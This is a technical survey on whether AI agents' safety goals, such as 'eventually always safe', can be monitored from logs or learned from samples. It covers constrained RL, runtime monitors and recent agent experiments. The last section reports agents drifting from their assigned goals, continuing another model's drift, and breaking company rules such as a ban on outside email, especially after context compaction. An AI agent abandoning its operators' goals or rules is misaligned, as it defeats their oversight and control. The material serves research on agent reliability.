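Satisfying the constraint is also weaker than satisfying G safe. Suppose each unsafe step costs 1 and τ is 0.1. A policy that averages 0.1 unsafe steps per episode satisfies the constraint in every episode, yet it produces about 100 unsafe steps in 1,000 episodes and never stops producing them. Setting τ to 0 would rule this out, but the guarantees described below would no longer apply, because they assume that some policy costs strictly less than τ and a cost cannot be negative.

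The popular *primal-dual* algorithms train the agent to maximize its reward minus λ times its cost. They raise λ when the cost is above the threshold and lower it when the cost is below. According to *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), these algorithms do not guarantee that the agent satisfies the constraints during training.

An invented example shows why. In each episode the agent picks either a risky option, with reward 1 and cost 1, or a safe option, with reward 0 and cost 0. The threshold is 0.5. λ starts at 0 and changes by a tenth of the excess cost after each episode. The agent picks the risky option 20 times, until λ reaches 1, and then alternates between the safe and the risky option forever. Its long-run average cost equals the threshold, but every second episode exceeds it by 0.5.

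Whether an algorithm like this counts as safe depends on how one adds up the violations. The table gives four possible patterns, and the first is the example.

| Excess cost in episode k | Signed total after K episodes | Episodes with an excess above 0.1 | Do violations stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for 20 episodes, then −0.5 and 0.5 in turn | never above 10 | infinitely many | no |
| 0.5 in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, otherwise 0 | about 0.5√K | infinitely many | no |
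| 1/k | about ln K | 9 | no |
| 0.5 for 1,000 episodes, then 0 | 500 from then on | 1,000 | yes |

Many earlier guarantees limit the total violation to roughly √K after K episodes. All four patterns meet that standard, because the average violation shrinks to zero in each.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) obtained stronger results in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*. If the designer already has a policy that costs strictly less than τ, their first algorithm satisfies the constraint in every episode with high probability. It follows the known policy until it has enough data, then considers only policies whose pessimistically estimated cost is within τ. This guarantee resembles G safe, but it applies to the constraint in each episode instead of to individual steps.

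The second algorithm works without a known safe policy and keeps the total violation below a bound that does not grow with K. This total is signed, so episodes that stay under the limit can offset episodes that exceed it. The alternating pattern in the table has a bounded total although its violations never stop, so a bounded signed total does not imply persistence.

*A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) counts violations instead. With probability at least 1 − δ, its algorithm limits the number of episodes with an excess above ε, for every ε > 0 at once. This excludes the first two patterns. The algorithm stops the oscillation by adding a bonus for random choices, which makes the policy change smoothly as λ changes, then slowly reducing the bonus. In a simple test environment it converged, while the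 alternatives oscillated or failed to converge.

For each ε, the result is a persistence guarantee that the excess eventually stays at or below ε. The excess may still never reach zero. In the 1/k pattern, only 9 episodes have an excess above 0.1 and only 99 above 0.01, but every episode violates the constraint.

A safety margin closes this gap. Suppose the real threshold is 0.5 and the designer trains the agent with a threshold of 0.4. Only finitely many episodes then exceed 0.4 by more than 0.1, so from some episode on the agent always satisfies the real constraint. The agent gives up some reward for this margin, and the method requires that some policy have a cost below 0.4.

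The guarantee may also take effect very late. The bound on the number of violating episodes contains the factors H²⁵ and 1/ε⁷, where H is the number of steps in an episode. For ten-step episodes and ε = 0.1, the product of these two factors alone is 10³². This is an upper limit, not a prediction, but it is far too high for an operator to use in estimating when the violations will end.

### What a log can settle

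A *monitor* reads a log step by step and gives a verdict as soon as no continuation could change it. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) analyses monitors with three verdicts: true, false and unknown. For G safe, the verdict on the email log changes from unknown to false at step 12. For FG safe and GF safe, it always stays unknown, because after any step the log could continue safely forever or unsafely forever. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) calls recurrence goals *non-monitorable* for this reason.

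A monitor can do more if it can observe the system's states and restart the system. *Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains* (Esparza, Kiefer and colleagues, 2020) considers a finite Markov chain whose size, structure and probabilities are unknown. A deployed agent with a fixed policy is such a system if its environment is finite and random. The paper's monitor restarts the system whenever the run looks likely to fail.

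For FG safe, the monitor checks for loops. Suppose the email agent has the states "idle", "writing" and "leak", and only "leak" is unsafe. After the sequence leak, idle, writing, idle, the agent appears to be in a loop between idle and writing, which are both safe, so the monitor lets the run continue despite the early leak. After the sequence idle, writing, leak, idle, the apparent loop includes the leak, so the monitor restarts the agent.

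If FG safe has positive probability, then with probability 1 the monitor restarts the system only finitely many times, and the run after the last restart satisfies the goal. But an operator watching the monitor can never confirm that a restart was the last, because "eventually there are no more restarts" is itself a persistence claim.

This cautious monitor can also be very slow. Suppose the agent has to pass through 20 unsafe states on its way to a safe one, and at each step it stays where it is with probability 0.5. The monitor treats every delay as an unsafe loop and restarts the agent, so only about one attempt in a million gets through all 20 states. Esparza and colleagues therefore designed a bolder monitor, which waits for an unsafe loop to repeat more often before restarting the agent.

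### Which goals an agent can learn from samples

A learning agent has a harder task than a monitor because it must find a good policy as well as judge its current one. Yang and colleagues determined which temporal goals allow a guarantee after finitely many samples. They call a goal learnable if an algorithm can, in every environment, have a probability of at least 1 − δ of finding a policy whose chance of success is within ε of the best. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

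They proved that a goal expressed in LTL is learnable in this sense if and only if it is *finitary*, meaning that there is some fixed number of steps H after which every run has definitely succeeded or failed. "Safe for the first 100 steps" is finitary, but G safe, FG safe and GF safe are not.

Their counterexample consists of two environments. Both have a starting state g and two states, h and q, that the agent can never leave. In the first environment, action 1 leads from g to h with probability p, and action 2 leads from g to q with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g. The second environment is the same with the two actions swapped.

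States g and h are safe, and q is unsafe. An agent that always takes the right action reaches h with probability 1 and satisfies all three goals, while one that always takes the wrong action reaches q with probability 1 and satisfies none. Until the agent has seen a transition out of g, it has no evidence about which environment it is in, so its choice is no better than a random guess.

The probability of seeing no such transition in N attempts is (1 − p)ᴺ. To choose correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent therefore needs

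N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, that is 161 attempts if p is 0.01, 1,609 if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Because p can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples is enough for every environment, even with a simulator that lets the agent try any action in any state.

The general proof uses runs that satisfy a goal but could still fail it by changing course after any number of steps. For FG safe, "safe forever" is such a run, since it can turn into "unsafe forever" at any point. Every goal that is not finitary has a run like this, or a failing run that could still satisfy the goal by changing course after any number of steps. Yang and colleagues construct a pair of environments like the one above from either kind of run.

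They also tested several existing algorithms, including the two-discount method of Bozkurt and colleagues, on the goal F h. As p fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the algorithms needed more and more samples to find a near-optimal policy with probability 0.9.

The theorem does not contradict the proofs that these algorithms converge. An algorithm can be guaranteed to find an optimal policy eventually even if nobody can say in advance how many samples it needs. This kind of convergence is also a persistence claim, because it says that the learner's policy is eventually always near-optimal. The theorem is also consistent with the results on constrained learning, where every episode ends after H steps, so the goal within an episode is finitary.

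In this respect, persistence is no harder than recurrence. The same pair of environments is a counterexample for both, and also for safety from the first step.

### What restores a guarantee

The guarantee is possible again if the designer knows more about the environment. If the designer knows that p is at least 0.01 in the pair above, 161 attempts are enough, because the agent sees an informative transition in about 80 per cent of cases and guesses correctly in half of the rest. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm that gives the guarantee more generally when the designer knows the environment's smallest transition probability. Another 2014 algorithm, by Fu and Topcu, relies on knowing how long the environment takes to settle into a steady pattern.

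The assumption has to be correct, however. If the designer assumes that p is at least 0.01 and it is really 0.001, the agent sees no informative transition in 161 attempts in about 85 per cent of cases, so its chance of choosing correctly is about 57 per cent instead of 90 per cent.

In a finite environment, knowing which transitions are possible is enough for a computer to check whether a fixed memoryless policy satisfies FG safe with probability 1. The check requires no samples and no transition probabilities.

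Other approaches change the goal. Littman and colleagues proposed *geometric LTL* in 2017, which gives each "always" and "eventually" a random time limit. If "always safe" expires with probability 0.01 at each step, it covers about 100 steps on average. An agent that fails after every 99 safe steps would then pass about 63 per cent of the time, although it never stops failing. Yang and colleagues leave open whether goals of this type are learnable. They conjecture that goals are learnable if they have a fixed tuning parameter, such as ζ in Hahn and colleagues' reward schemes.

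A simpler goal is "safe at every step from step T on", which replaces the unknown settling time with a deadline chosen in advance. A single failure at or after step T then shows that the goal was not met. With T = 500, the email log fails at step 640, and with T = 700 it passes so far.

A cap limits the number of failures instead of their timing. "At most k unsafe steps" is false as soon as failure k + 1 occurs, so it is a safety property. An automaton can check it with k + 2 states by counting up to k failures and moving to a sink at the next one. With k = 0, the cap is the same as G safe. A run satisfies FG safe exactly when it satisfies the cap for some k, so persistence allows any finite number of unsafe steps, with no bound fixed in advance.

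Amjad and colleagues prove a mirror image of this for recurrence. "At least i safe steps" is monitorable for every number i, meaning that a definite verdict always remains possible. GF safe, which requires all these conditions to hold together, is not monitorable. Since a property is monitorable whenever its negation is, each cap is also monitorable, but "some cap holds" is not.

The cap also has drawbacks. With k = 2, it rejects the email agent at step 640, even if the agent never fails again. It also doesn't restrict when the permitted failures happen, so an agent that has behaved well for ten years may still be allowed another. The agent must keep count of its failures, since a risk that was acceptable at the start may be unacceptable after failure k. If unsafe steps bring in extra reward, an agent trained to respect the cap has an incentive to use all k permitted failures.

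We still cannot confirm from a log that a cap or a deadline will hold forever. Neither one makes the goal learnable, because state q in the counterexample is unsafe forever and so violates any cap and any deadline. The goal is learnable only if the requirement also ends at some point.

| Requirement | Can a log refute it? | Can a log confirm it? | Learnable in every environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
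| GF safe | no | no | no |
| FG safe | no | no | no |
| G safe | yes | no | no |
| Safe from step T on | yes | no | no |
| At most k unsafe steps | yes | no | no |
| Safe from step T to step H | yes | yes | yes |
| At most k unsafe steps in the first H | yes | yes | yes |

A test can completely settle only the last two rows, and those rows don't cover any step after H. How much that matters depends on how often the agent fails. Suppose an agent never stops failing at random, on average once in 1,000 steps. It will eventually exceed any cap on failures, but it has about a 99 per cent chance of staying within a cap of 10 during a 5,000-step test.

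### Rule-keeping in current agents

Many current agents are language models that use software tools over many steps, following a goal or rules written into their *context*, the text the model can see. Several recent experiments measure how well these agents keep to those instructions. The results are not stated in temporal logic, and all the tests are finite, most of them short.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal. The agent manages a simulated share portfolio with a goal such as maximising profit, while emails and news articles push it towards a competing goal such as cutting emissions. Runs under this pressure lasted 30 steps, and the researchers repeated each with 20 random seeds. All four models tested, from 2024, drifted to some degree. In the hardest setting, the best model kept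 almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 *tokens* (the word fragments in which models read text).

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the 30-step test with newer models and 10 seeds. Only GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted beyond minor fluctuations. The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and many continued its drift over the next 10 steps. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder version with a long temporary goal.

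The two studies also score drift differently. Arike and colleagues add up investments over the whole run, so an agent that invests wrongly for 10 steps and correctly for 20 still has a drift score of about 0.33 at the end. Menon and colleagues score the current portfolio, so an agent that corrects its holdings returns to 0. The current score is closer to FG safe, which allows early failures, while the cumulative score is closer to a count of failures.

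Even a perfect result would not rule out many failures over a longer run. If every step carried the same independent risk, ten clean runs of 30 steps, or 300 steps in all, would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the risk is below about 1 per cent. An agent at that limit would fail about 100 times in 10,000 steps.

The risk is also unlikely to stay constant during a run, because the context changes. When the context grows too long, the software around the model often replaces older parts with a summary, which is called *compaction*. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested what happens when the replaced part contains a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. The main experiment covered seven models and 1,323 episodes. No model broke the rule while it was visible, but after one compaction the models broke it in 30 per cent of episodes on average, and the two worst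 in 59 per cent.

The summary had usually left out the rule. In a sample of 81 episodes with compaction, the models never broke a rule that the summary kept, but broke 40 per cent of the rules it left out. Adding the rule back after every compaction returned violations to zero. The effect was much larger for arbitrary company rules than for norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number.

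An agent's clean record before compaction is therefore weak evidence that it has settled. Its policy has not changed, but its context is part of its state, so compaction puts it in a state in which it has not been tested. Counting the context as part of the state also causes a problem for the monitor of Esparza and colleagues. The monitor learns from repeated visits to the same state, and an agent whose context grows at every step never revisits one.

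Rules can also lose their effect while they are still in the context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials with 12 models in conversations of up to 25 turns. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73 per cent of trials at turn 5 and 33 per cent at turn 16, but it included a required incident number every time. The amount of text in the context predicted failures, while the number of turns made almost no difference on its own.

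The rules in that experiment concern formatting, so they are only a proxy for safety rules. The effect also varied between models, and Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any depth. The contrast between banned and required items does not match the one between persistence and recurrence, since "never use bullet points" and "always include the number" are both requirements of the form G.

The benchmark *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) uses "persistence" in another sense, to mean that an agent keeps going until it finishes a task. Encouraging agents to do this led to more rule violations across 12 open models, mostly by agents that had already read the rule and written it down. An agent can thus become more persistent in pursuing its task and less likely to satisfy FG safe.
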